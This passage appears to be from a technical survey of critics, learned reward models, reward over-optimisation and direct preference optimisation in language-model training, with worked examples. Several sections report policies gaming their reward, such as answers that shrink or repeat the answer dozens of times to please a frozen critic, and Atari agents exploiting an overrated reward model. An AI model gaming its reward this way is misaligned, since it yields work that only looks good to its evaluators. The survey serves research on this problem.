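Developers can also use hidden information without a critic, by giving it to a second copy of the model and training the policy to imitate that copy. This changes the goal of training, whereas hidden information in a baseline affects only the noise in the gradient. The informed copy may favour reasoning that makes sense only to someone who already has the answer, and the policy would then learn to imitate steps it has no grounds for taking.

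Venkatraman and colleagues also tested a compromise called TETHER for critics without hidden information. Its baseline is (1 − ρ) times the leave-one-out average plus ρ times the critic's estimate. The weight ρ starts at 0 and rises if the mixture would have predicted earlier rewards better. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks. It also beat the group average on Reasoning Gym and formal proofs, but tied with it on CodeIO and lost to it on Sudoku, where relying early on a poor critic seems to do lasting damage.

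### A critic that reasons first

A critic without the solved grid might do better if it could work through the puzzle before giving its estimate. An ordinary critic produces its estimate in one pass through a fixed number of layers. In April 2026, Shan and colleagues drew on proofs that, if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, some value functions require more sequential computation than any such network can perform. Writing out intermediate reasoning removes this limit. However, the proofs concern specially constructed problems, and a critic for ordinary mathematics may only need a good approximation.

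To test the idea directly, Shan and colleagues trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed policy, with ten runs at each size. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the small ones, and results varied widely between runs. They then trained critics that write a few hundred tokens of reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. These were more accurate at every size, improved with more parameters, and varied much less between runs.

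The reasoning critic also learns by reinforcement. When it estimates v and the final reward is r, its own reward is 1 − (r − v)². If 70% of attempts succeed from some point, an estimate of 0.7 gets an average reward of 0.79, while an estimate of 1 gets 0.70, so the critic does best by reporting the true probability. Its prompt also gives the policy's size and recent success rate, which matter because value depends on which policy will finish the answer. Even with these hints, GPT-5, a much stronger model, had a mean squared error of 0.129, against 0.051 for the trained 8-billion-parameter critic. GPT-5 could probably judge whether a partial proof was sound, but it had not been trained to predict how often this particular policy would complete one.

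When the critics had to pick the best of eight possible next passages, the reasoning critic succeeded 33% of the time and the ordinary one 20%, against 12.5% for guessing. The policy improved less. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 50.0% for GRPO and 50.9% for PPO with an ordinary pretrained critic, each over three runs. The reasoning critic's single run reached 51.9%, compared with 51.2% for the best run with an ordinary critic. Each training step with the reasoning critic took about 2.1 times as much computation as in ordinary PPO and 3.8 times as much as in GRPO. All methods were compared at the same number of steps, so the reasoning critic's run used more computation. Running several completions from every intermediate point would avoid a learned critic, but Shan and colleagues estimate that one such method would take 4.3 times as much computation as PPO.

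### Critics that separate answers but not steps

The usual argument for a critic is that it can assign credit to single steps. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues reported in September 2026 that ordinary critics often fail to do this. They took 64 answers to mathematics problems, stopped each at 19 points, and had the policy finish it at least 128 times from each point. The share of correct completions gives a close estimate of the true value at that point. This share often jumped between neighbouring points while the critic's estimate barely moved or moved the other way. Over training, the critic became better at separating successful answers from failed ones, but its estimates within each answer became flatter, which Li and colleagues call value flattening.

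They trace it partly to the critic's loss. When the only reward comes at the end, every token in an answer has the same target R. For T estimates v₁ to v_T with mean v̄, the loss splits into two parts:

(1/T) Σₜ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σₜ (vₜ − v̄)².

The second part is the variance of the estimates within the answer. In the failed repair above, the estimates were 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2, and R was 0. The loss is 0.230, of which 0.188 comes from the mean and 0.042 from the variance. A critic that gave 0.433 at every step would have a lower loss on this attempt, even though the original estimates were exactly right.

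This can't be the whole explanation, because over enough attempts the true values give the lowest average loss. A state with a 70% chance of success, for example, leads to a reward of 1 in 70% of cases. But a language model seldom reaches the same half-written answer twice, so its critic has to generalise from one outcome per answer. Li and colleagues also found that neighbouring tokens, whose inputs are nearly identical, produce nearly identical updates. Thousands of these updates pull the estimates within an answer toward the same number.

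Their remedy, SP³O, trains the critic at only three points, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each answer, with a fourth at 95% for long answers. The critic still supplies a baseline for every token. These are the average accuracies for two sizes of model:

| Test | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 billion parameters | 37.6% | 39.3% | 45.6% |
| Mathematics, 8 billion parameters | 48.5% | 47.9% | 50.5% |
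| Other reasoning, 4 billion parameters | 52.0% | 56.4% | 59.3% |
| Other reasoning, 8 billion parameters | 64.4% | 64.9% | 66.4% |

Sparse training alone doesn't account for the gain. With three randomly placed points, the smaller model scored 36.6% in mathematics, below ordinary PPO, although the variance term covered just as few estimates. The spacing of the points and whether they cover the end of the answer therefore seem to matter more than their number. Leaving out the fourth point lowered the score by 1.5 percentage points and raised the rate of repetitive output from 1% to 18%. SP³O also reduced the critic's error by 11% to 36%, but Li and colleagues measured this only at the three points where they had trained the critic.

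Flattening the critic doesn't change the expected gradient, because a flat critic is still a valid baseline. But it adds noise, which can matter when PPO takes several steps on each batch.

### A critic as the only reward

In September, another team (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave the critic a larger role in *Unlocking the Critic*. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter policy and critic with ordinary PPO, using about 563,000 answers that a verifier had marked right or wrong. They then froze the critic and continued training the policy with the critic's judgement as its only reward. They call this Reward-Free Policy Optimization because the second stage uses no verifier, although the verifier's earlier marks still influence the policy through the critic.

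The frozen critic ranked finished answers well. After the first 256 tokens of an answer, it ranked a successful attempt above a failed one 96% of the time, but mostly because it recognised easy problems. When both attempts were at the same problem, it ranked them correctly only 53% of the time after 256 tokens, which is close to chance, and about 84% of the time after 4,096. This fits the finding in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* that critics learn broad differences between answers more easily than differences between steps.

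The critic also scored longer answers lower, even when they were just as correct. The method therefore subtracts a correction for length, then uses a fixed threshold to turn the result into a reward of 1 or 0. On the 512 marked answers used to set the correction and threshold, this reward agreed with the verifier 93.4% of the time.

After 300 steps, the critic-trained policy averaged 41.1% on four tests, against 41.8% for a policy that continued with the verifier. Both had started from 40.0%, so the verifier added only 1.8 percentage points in this stage, and a difference between the two methods would have been hard to detect. Training with the critic took 281 processor-hours instead of 388 because the critic no longer needed updates, though preparing it and the initial policy had taken about 940. The critic can also score an unfinished answer. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, which cut off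 about half the answers, the critic-trained policy averaged 47.6% in validation and the verifier-trained one 46.6%.

Li, Li and colleagues also attribute the critic's reputation for instability to making several policy updates per batch, rather than to the critic itself. In their logs, 23 of 29 runs that made several updates per batch failed, compared with 8 of 45 that made one. The runs also differed in batch size, reward and starting model, so the logs support this explanation but don't establish it.

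The length bias does more harm when the critic supplies the reward than when it supplies only a baseline. Suppose the repair agent is equally likely to write a short change that works 60% of the time or a long one that works 70% of the time, and a biased critic rates the finished short change at 0.7 and the long one at 0.6. If tests supply the reward and the critic only a baseline, the expected gradient on the log-odds of the long change is 0.25 × (0.7 − 0.6) = +0.025, whatever the critic estimated before the choice. A bad estimate makes the gradient noisier and learning slower. If the critic supplies the reward, the expected gradient is 0.25 × (0.6 − 0.7) = −0.025, so the policy learns to prefer the worse change, and more attempts make that outcome more certain.

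The experiments produced the same reversal. In an earlier run, Li and colleagues used the critic's uncorrected score as the reward. Answers became 73% shorter within 100 steps and validation accuracy fell by 17 percentage points, while the critic's scores rose further above the true success rate. With the length correction but no threshold, accuracy on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition peaked at 29.2%, compared with 25.0% with a verifier. It then fell to 16.2%, below where it had started, by which point the policy was stating its answer 68 times per response.

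The threshold prevented this collapse because raising a score above it brought no extra reward. The critic and the verifier still diverged, and by step 300 the critic was accepting about 5 percentage points more answers than the verifier would have. In ordinary PPO, new rewards would have corrected the critic's estimates, but a frozen critic that supplies the reward is a reward model, and nothing in the training loop corrects it.

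## Learning what to reward apart from how to act

The frozen critic in that experiment had learned from a verifier's marks. If the repair agent must also explain the bug to the program's users, there are no such marks for its explanations. People find it hard to score explanations consistently out of ten, but most can say which of two is clearer. Preference-based reward modelling fits a score to many such choices and then trains the policy to raise that score.

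### Fitting a score to comparisons

Earlier researchers had tried this on small problems. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made it work with deep neural networks, using three processes that run at the same time:

1. The policy acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to raise the reward model's score.
2. People watch pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and choose the better one.
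3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to all the choices collected so far.

The first process used an actor-critic method for Atari games, so the Atari agents had a critic as well as a reward model.

The third process uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If the reward model gives two explanations the scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

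P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If A and B have equal scores, the model gives a 50% probability that the person will choose A. This rises to 75% if A's score is 1.1 higher and 90% if it is 2.2 higher. For clips, each score is the sum of the predicted rewards over the clip. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. When A's score is 1.1 higher, the loss is 0.29 if the person chose A and 1.39 if the person chose B.

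Each choice of A raises the difference in proportion to 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, and each choice of B lowers it in proportion to 0.75. If three people in four choose A, these changes cancel (0.75 × 0.25 = 0.25 × 0.75) and the difference stays at 1.1. The predictions depend only on the difference, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change them. The added constant does no harm in training, since a baseline subtracts it anyway. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95% however far apart the scores are.

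The method needed little feedback:

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning in most games, matching the true reward in some |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Driving level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Level for much of the time |

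The last two tasks had no existing reward function. People judged less than 1% of the agents' experience and took three to five seconds per comparison, so even an Atari game needed only about five hours of human work. Christiano and colleagues estimated that each game cost about $36 in labour and $25 in computing.

The agent sometimes learned better from human choices than from the official reward. In the game Enduro, an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom earns points. The human judges favoured any progress towards overtaking, and the agent learned from that. But in Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level with human feedback, possibly because the short clips were confusing.

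### The case for a separate reward

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) developed this method into a general proposal where a system learns what to achieve separately from how to achieve it. Their main assumption is that for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. For example, anyone can recognise a backflip, even though few people could control a simulated robot's joints well enough to demonstrate one. They compare this to computer science problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check, such as finding a route that visits every point in a network exactly once.

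The assumption that judging an answer is easier than giving one fails for a yes-or-no question when the user wants only the answer, because both take as much knowledge. Leike and colleagues say it holds if the user also wants an explanation. For outcomes too large or technical for a person to judge alone, they propose recursive reward modelling, in which agents trained on easier tasks help with the judging. One agent might summarise the plot of a novel and another check its grammar, so that a person could judge the novel without reading all of it. They leave open whether the helpers' mistakes would accumulate from one round to the next.

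If the assumption is right, people can train an agent to do things they can't do themselves. But this argument is about where the feedback comes from and doesn't require a second network, since some methods use the same comparisons and derive the reward from the policy itself.

The other arguments do depend on having a separate reward model. Developers can reuse it, replacing the agent with a more capable one without collecting all the feedback again. They can also test it by itself. When a single network has learned everything from feedback, a bad explanation might result from a wrong standard of clarity or from poor writing. With a separate reward model, developers can find out which by having it score explanations that people have already ranked. Leike and colleagues show such a test on nine Atari games, comparing the learned rewards with the true score. The rewards followed the score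 well in games such as Beamrider and Hero, and badly in others, including Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. Passing the test doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because a policy can still fail to learn from a correct reward.

A learned goal may also transfer better than learned actions. An agent that copies an engineer's edits may have nothing useful to copy in an unfamiliar program, but the goal of a working program still applies. Inverse reinforcement learning, for which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms in 2000, tries to recover such a goal from observed behaviour. Behaviour alone doesn't determine the goal, though, because a reward of zero for everything makes every action equally good and is therefore consistent with any behaviour.

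Leike and colleagues say only that learned rewards "might" generalise more easily than behaviour, citing one 2018 study by Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues. They also think a change of setting is a more serious problem for the reward model than for the policy. Further training can sometimes repair the policy if the reward model still works in the new setting, but it makes the policy worse if the reward model fails. So the argument is convincing for a correct reward, but much less so for a learned one, which may be wrong outside its training data.

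### Over-optimisation

In an Atari experiment reported by Leike and colleagues, Borja Ibarz and colleagues tested the reuse argument directly. They froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The reward model's score kept rising while the actual game score collapsed, because the agent had learned behaviour that the reward model overrated.

This is usually called over-optimisation. Measuring it requires knowing the true quality of thousands of answers, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimised against a proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

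They optimised in two ways. The simpler is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The policy's weights don't change, but the selected answers follow a different distribution, whose KL divergence from the original is log n − (n − 1)/n. The other way was reinforcement learning with PPO. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores followed these formulas:

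- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how soon the improvement reverses. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, values chosen only for easy arithmetic, the first formula becomes R = d(1 − 0.1d). The gold score is 0.9 at d = 1, peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, and returns to its starting value of 0 at d = 10. Reaching d = 5 by best-of-n would take about 200 billion answers per prompt, whereas Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000, where d is about 3.2. They had chosen the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results at larger n well.

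They suggest two causes for the shortfall, the first of which is noise. If a proxy score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. More selection still improves the answers, so this kind of noise can't make the curve turn down. They attribute the downturn mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer explanations were always clearer in that data, the reward model may learn to reward length even when it no longer helps.

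More data and larger reward models helped, although reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A penalty on KL divergence, a common safeguard, had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score reached at a given divergence. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, which is mildly reassuring for reusing a reward model with a larger policy. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which the policies they tested could not do.

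Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the overoptimization formula from reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons. It used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

### Newer measurements

The 2022 experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation and didn't find a clean rule for the effect of data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. Suppose the true quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The best of N independent answers is then about σ√(2 log N) better than average. A dataset of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers, of which some fraction p is relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no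 information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those roughly 2pM. Limiting the KL divergence to K gives a second ceiling, σ√(2K). The lower of the two applies:

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

To use the data fully without diverging further than it supports, developers should let the permitted divergence grow in line with log(pM), which increases slowly. If every comparison were relevant to every prompt, increasing the dataset from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the data ceiling by only 37%. The formula levels off and never falls because it describes the best possible use of the data, and a real reward model can do worse.

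Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, selecting from up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The highest gold score that each proxy reached did grow roughly as √(log M). For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain at that size, but √(log M) fitted significantly better than the plain logarithm for the two larger proxies. The pattern held when they added enough noise to flip a third of the preferences.

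Selecting from 8,192 answers gives a divergence of only 8.0, and the peaks for the largest datasets could lie beyond that. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted answers that the starting model had already written, rather than training a policy. Training can produce answers that the starting model would almost never write, and those are the answers that a reward model is most likely to score too highly.

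A training experiment from March 2026 suggests that even small errors in an evaluator can harm training. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with three different verifiers. Each verifier received the correct answer and only had to decide whether the policy's answer was equivalent. The problems came in two sets, one with mostly short numerical answers and the other with complex answers such as matrices and piecewise functions. The last two columns give the trained model's average score over the same eight tests. Before training, the model averaged 13.3.

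| Verifier | Agreement with people on disputed answers | Trained on simple answers | Trained on complex answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify, a rule-based program | 6% | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| general-verifier, 1.5 billion parameters | 83% | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a general language model | 95% | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The verifier with 83% agreement worked well on simple answers, but on complex ones it left the model worse than before training. The model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition fell from 12.5% to 0.4%, although that competition has simple numerical answers. The 6% for the rule-based program is misleadingly low, because Aggarwal and colleagues built the agreement test from cases where the program disagreed with another strong model. Even so, the table shows that agreement on a fixed sample poorly predicts how an evaluator will perform in training. The policy's answers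 change during training, and wrong answers that the verifier accepts become more common. Aggarwal and colleagues don't establish which errors caused the decline.

### Why a frozen reward model goes stale

A reward model can therefore become less accurate without changing. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, attribute this to the number of possible texts. Each sequence of tokens is a different state, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ sequences of ten tokens. A dataset can cover only a tiny fraction of them. As training changes the policy, the policy's texts become less and less like the ones people compared, and the reward model has to extrapolate.

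Christiano and colleagues had already seen this in the video game Pong. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it kept repeating the same rally. The early clips had taught the reward model only part of the task. People could have marked down those endless rallies if they had seen them, so Christiano and colleagues recommend collecting comparisons throughout training.

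Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to estimate the benefit of refreshing the reward model during training. If developers use k reward models, counting the first, and replace them at equal intervals of distance, the predicted gold score at distance d rises by βd log k. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single reward model gives a peak score of 1.36 at d = 2.7. Replacing it halfway (k = 2) would raise the score at that distance to 2.30. This prediction assumes that each new reward model is as good for the changed policy as the first was for the original, and that the distances add up. It also fails for very frequent refreshing, because the formula is unreliable at short distances. Fresh data doesn't reduce the noise within each round.

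Aggarwal and colleagues tried a different remedy, which they call RLLM, for reinforcement learning with a language model as the reward model. Their evaluator writes out its reasoning before it gives a score, and it learns from answers written by the policy it will later judge. The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 answers to each of a set of difficult mathematics problems, and GPT-OSS-120B marked them right or wrong. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter evaluator by reinforcement learning on a balanced selection of 18,774 marked answers, with a reward of 1 whenever its verdict matched the mark. In the second stage, they trained the policy with the evaluator's scores as the reward. In the main experiment, this stage used 3,000 problems whose answers a rule-based program could not check, and the evaluator received no reference answers.

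The resulting policies did better on mathematics tests than policies trained with a conventional reward model or with a rule-based verifier, and the advantage was largest when the training problems were hard to check. RLLM also did better at following open-ended instructions. But the conventional reward model had only 8 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of written reasoning from the effect of model size.

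The comparison between judges is more informative about staleness. The judge trained on the policy's own answers gave better results than judges trained on another model's answers. It also outperformed GPT-OSS-120B, the larger model that had graded its training data, when that model was used as the reward model without further training. Familiarity with a particular policy helped more than general ability, as it did in Shan and colleagues' comparison of a small trained critic with GPT-5.

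RLLM only partly solves the staleness problem. The judge learns from the policy as it was before the second stage, then stays fixed while the policy changes. It starts out well matched to the policy, but a long enough training run could still make the policy's answers too different from those the judge was trained on. Repeating the first stage periodically would be the obvious extension, but it would require new marks and more training for a judge almost twenty times the policy's size.

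Aggarwal and colleagues found that large improvements from this method also require a judge considerably more capable than the policy. Such a judge is easy to find for a policy with 1.7 billion parameters, but the developers of the most capable model available have no stronger model to use as its judge. They would have to assume, as Leike and colleagues did, that judging is easier than doing, or give the judge information that the policy lacks.

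## Reading the reward out of the policy itself

Preference-based training normally fits a reward model to people's choices, then trains a policy to raise that model's score. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that one model can serve as both. Its method, DPO, trains the policy directly on those choices, and a reward can then be calculated from the policy's probabilities. DPO needs no critic and no new answers during training.

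### From a reward to a policy and back

Ordinary preference training raises the reward while penalising distance from the starting policy. For a prompt x and answers y, it looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where r is the reward, π₀ is the starting policy and β is the strength of the penalty. DPO follows from this objective in four steps.

1. Define a new policy that multiplies each answer's starting probability by an exponential of its reward: π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.
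2. Substituting this definition turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the best policy.
3. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of its best policy: r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x).
4. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers have the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels.

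The last step makes the method practical, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible text and can't be computed. The remaining part of the reward, β log(π/π₀), is called the implicit reward. DPO puts it into the usual loss for comparisons and adjusts the policy until its implicit rewards predict people's choices. Rafailov and colleagues also note that β log Z(x) acts as a value function for the starting policy. Ordinary training may need a critic to estimate this term and reduce noise, but DPO doesn't because the term cancels.

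Suppose the repair agent can explain the bug in only two ways. It starts out giving explanation A 20% of the time and B 80%, and three people in four prefer A. As in the previous section, a reward model would score A 1.1 points above B. With β = 1, this lead multiplies A's weight by e^1.1, or about 3. The weights are 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for A and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for B, so Z is 1.4 and the best policy gives A 43% of the time and B 57%.

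We can now recover the reward from these probabilities. A's implicit reward is log(0.43/0.2) = 0.76 and B's is log(0.57/0.8) = −0.34, a difference of 1.1. DPO reaches the same policy without computing this difference. It starts with both implicit rewards at zero, which predicts an even split, and adjusts the two explanations' probabilities until the predicted preference for A is 75%.

The trained policy still gives B more often than A, although its implicit reward is higher for A. The implicit reward measures how far training has moved an answer's probability from where it started. A weaker penalty lets training move the probabilities further, and with β = 0.5 the best policy would give A 69% of the time.

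### What the derivation proves

Two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt predict the same choices and have the same best policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every group of rewards that differ only in this way includes one of the form β log(π/π₀). Writing the reward in terms of a policy therefore doesn't rule out any preferences that the Bradley–Terry model can express.

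This proves that a policy can encode a reward, but not that the reward is good. By the same algebra, any policy that gives nonzero probability to the same answers as π₀ is the best policy for its own implicit reward. For example, a policy trained to break programs encodes a reward for breaking them. If three people in four had preferred B because it flattered them, DPO would still have given B the higher reward.

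The proof also doesn't determine how the policy treats answers that nobody compared. Suppose there is a third explanation, C, and the policy starts with probabilities of 20% for A, 30% for B and 50% for C. Training could reduce A to 6% and B to 3%, leaving 91% for C. A's probability has been multiplied by 0.3 and B's by 0.1, so the difference in implicit reward is still log 3, or 1.1, and the policy fits the comparisons between A and B perfectly. But it now almost always gives an explanation that no one has judged. A separate reward model would also have to extrapolate to score C, so the practical question is which kind of model extrapolates better.

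DPO did better than PPO in the first experiments, in which Rafailov and colleagues trained models of up to 6 billion parameters. On Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO with a separate reward model. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, the figures were 36% and 26%. The researchers noted that DPO's generalisation still needed fuller study.

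### Why the longer route can work better

Later comparisons mostly favored training through a separate reward model. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, cite academic, industrial and open-source studies in which it beat direct training. DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons while the policy changes, a limitation Pan and colleagues also note. But this limitation doesn't explain much by itself. A reward model can score the policy's new answers, but it is trained on the same comparisons, so it can lose information about people's preferences but can't add any.

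Swamy and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, training a policy directly produces the same policy as fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning on it. The main condition is that the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same set of scoring functions. Fitting the reward model and training the policy directly then minimise the same loss over the same functions, so both find the same function. Reinforcement learning on that reward recovers the policy that encodes it. The result holds for any dataset, however small or narrow, but requires every stage to find its exact optimum. When the objective includes a starting policy, the policy network must also be able to represent the ideal solution.

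To find out which condition fails in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The policy and the reward model started from the same checkpoint and used the same human comparisons. Their architectures differed only in a final layer that turned the reward model's output into a single score. In the two-stage method, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy to prefer the top-ranked summary to the bottom-ranked one. This method therefore used the same training algorithm as direct DPO, which they had tuned carefully so that it scored well above earlier published results.

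The two-stage method still won, by 10 to 12 percentage points in one set of runs judged by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. It also improved a policy that DPO had already trained, without any new human judgements. These experiments tested several possible explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The two-stage method takes more training steps | Give direct DPO a second pass through the data | The two-stage method stays ahead |
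| It exploits quirks of the GPT-4o judge | Calculate the training objective itself | The two-stage method stays ahead |
| It stays closer to the starting policy | Apply the same penalty in both methods | The gap remains |
| Extra samples make the search easier | Add prompts, nearly tripling the samples | Almost no improvement |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Use only summaries from one policy, labelled by GPT-4o | The reward model still improves the DPO policy |

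The last test is less decisive than the others. When both methods started from the original policy on this narrow data, they performed about equally well, so varied data may explain part of the usual gap. Swamy and colleagues say only that none of these factors fully explains the gap.

Reward models generalised better to unfamiliar answers in these experiments, which is another possible explanation, but they were also better at predicting held-out choices from the same source as the training data. Scoring the whole answer with one number worked best, adding up the policy's token log-probabilities worked less well, and DPO's implicit reward, which also involves the starting policy, was worst. The models that predicted held-out choices best were also best at picking a summary from a large set of candidates. It is still unclear why one of two nearly identical networks should learn more from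 the same comparisons.

### A simple verifier narrows the search

Swamy and colleagues attribute the difference to the generation-verification gap, which is how much easier it is to judge a result than to produce it. They illustrate it with a maze, where a reward model needs only enough examples to learn that paths that reach the goal without crossing a wall are better than all others, while a policy needs to learn the best direction in every cell.

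The same applies to text. Suppose people prefer explanations of the bug that mention lists of even length. A reward model has to find that mention in a finished explanation. A policy has to favour, at every word, the continuations that lead to one. For a policy rewarded for both r and variety, the score of a token a after a partial answer s is

Q(s, a) = log Σ exp(r(y)),

where the sum runs over every complete answer y that begins with s and a. These scores are the numbers that the policy's final layer turns into probabilities, up to a constant at each step. DPO's implicit reward is therefore closer to a value function than to a reward. Converting these values into a policy takes only an exponential, and converting them back takes a logarithm. Getting from the reward to either one requires reinforcement learning.

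On this account, the two-stage method first finds a simple reward that fits the comparisons, then finds the best policy for it, so it searches only policies that are optimal for some simple reward. Direct training searches all policies, including many that fit the comparisons equally well but are optimal only for complicated rewards. Swamy and colleagues prove that direct training would do as well if it could search only the smaller set, again assuming that the networks can represent the solutions. But they know of no practical way to restrict the search except by learning the reward first.

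The two networks are the same size, so counting the functions each could represent gives the reward model no advantage. The hypothesis relies instead on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions from fewer examples. Swamy and colleagues take this tendency from earlier research and don't directly measure the complexity of what their models learned. To support the claim that judging summaries is easier than writing them, they show that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries almost as well as one of equal size, and that a larger one did no better. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models did perform better, but the smallest models they tested were far smaller than Swamy's.

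The hypothesis also predicts that the advantage should disappear in some cases, such as when answers are very short. If the answer is a single token, the policy's score for that token is its reward, and there is no later text to plan for. Swamy and colleagues approximated this with two-word summaries, and the reward model improved the DPO policy by at most about one percentage point. Two words also leave less room for improvement of any kind, so this test is only suggestive.

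The advantage should also disappear when the reward is as complicated as the policy. Swamy and colleagues replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words of a human-written summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. A model can score summaries this way only if it knows the human-written summary of each post, and a model that knows those summaries can write them out. In this test, the reward model gave no improvement. A second pass of direct DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy hadn't reached its limit.

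With unlimited comparisons, the data would determine the right policy everywhere, and even a perfect verifier wouldn't improve it. Summarisation seems far from that point, because the gap stayed roughly constant as Swamy and colleagues varied the amount of data up to the full set. They expect the gap to be larger for agents whose tasks require long plans, but didn't test this.

### Two rewards from one model

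Swamy and colleagues judged rewards mainly by the policies and choices they produced. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, studied the accuracy of the rewards themselves. They compared implicit reward models with explicit ones, which apply a small scoring layer to the language model's internal representation of the whole answer. Both models in each pair started from the same language model and learned from the same comparisons with the same loss.

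They first prove that a model doesn't have to learn to produce good answers in order to recognise them, which rules out one explanation for why implicit rewards are less accurate. An implicit reward can score every correct answer at least δ above every wrong one while the model's total probability of producing a correct answer rises by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). If δ is 1.1β, that factor is about 3, so a model that initially produced a correct answer once in a million attempts could learn to rank every correct answer above every wrong one and still produce a correct answer only about three times in a million.

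The proof shows that such a model exists, but training might not find it. Razin and colleagues therefore trained a 1-billion-parameter model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are round-trip versions of the routes in Leike and colleagues' example that are hard to find but easy to check. The implicit reward distinguished real cycles from false ones in 99.3% of new cases, and the explicit reward did so in 98.0%. The model behind the implicit reward generated no correct cycles.

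This contradicts Swamy and colleagues' claim that implicit rewards are less accurate because a generator is harder to learn, but it doesn't contradict the rest of their account. Razin and colleagues accept that a generation-verification gap may explain why policies trained through a reward model perform better. They argue only that it doesn't explain why the two kinds of reward differ in accuracy.

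Their explanation is that implicit rewards depend too heavily on exact wording. Suppose a policy continues "The function" with "fails" 40% of the time, "breaks" 40% and something else 20%. If people prefer an explanation that uses "fails", training might raise that word's probability to 70%. The probabilities must add up to 1, so if the others shrink in proportion, "breaks" falls to 20% and its implicit reward drops by 0.69β, although it means the same thing. An explicit reward depends on the model's internal representation, which tends to be similar for sentences with similar meanings, so training would probably raise the reward for both words.

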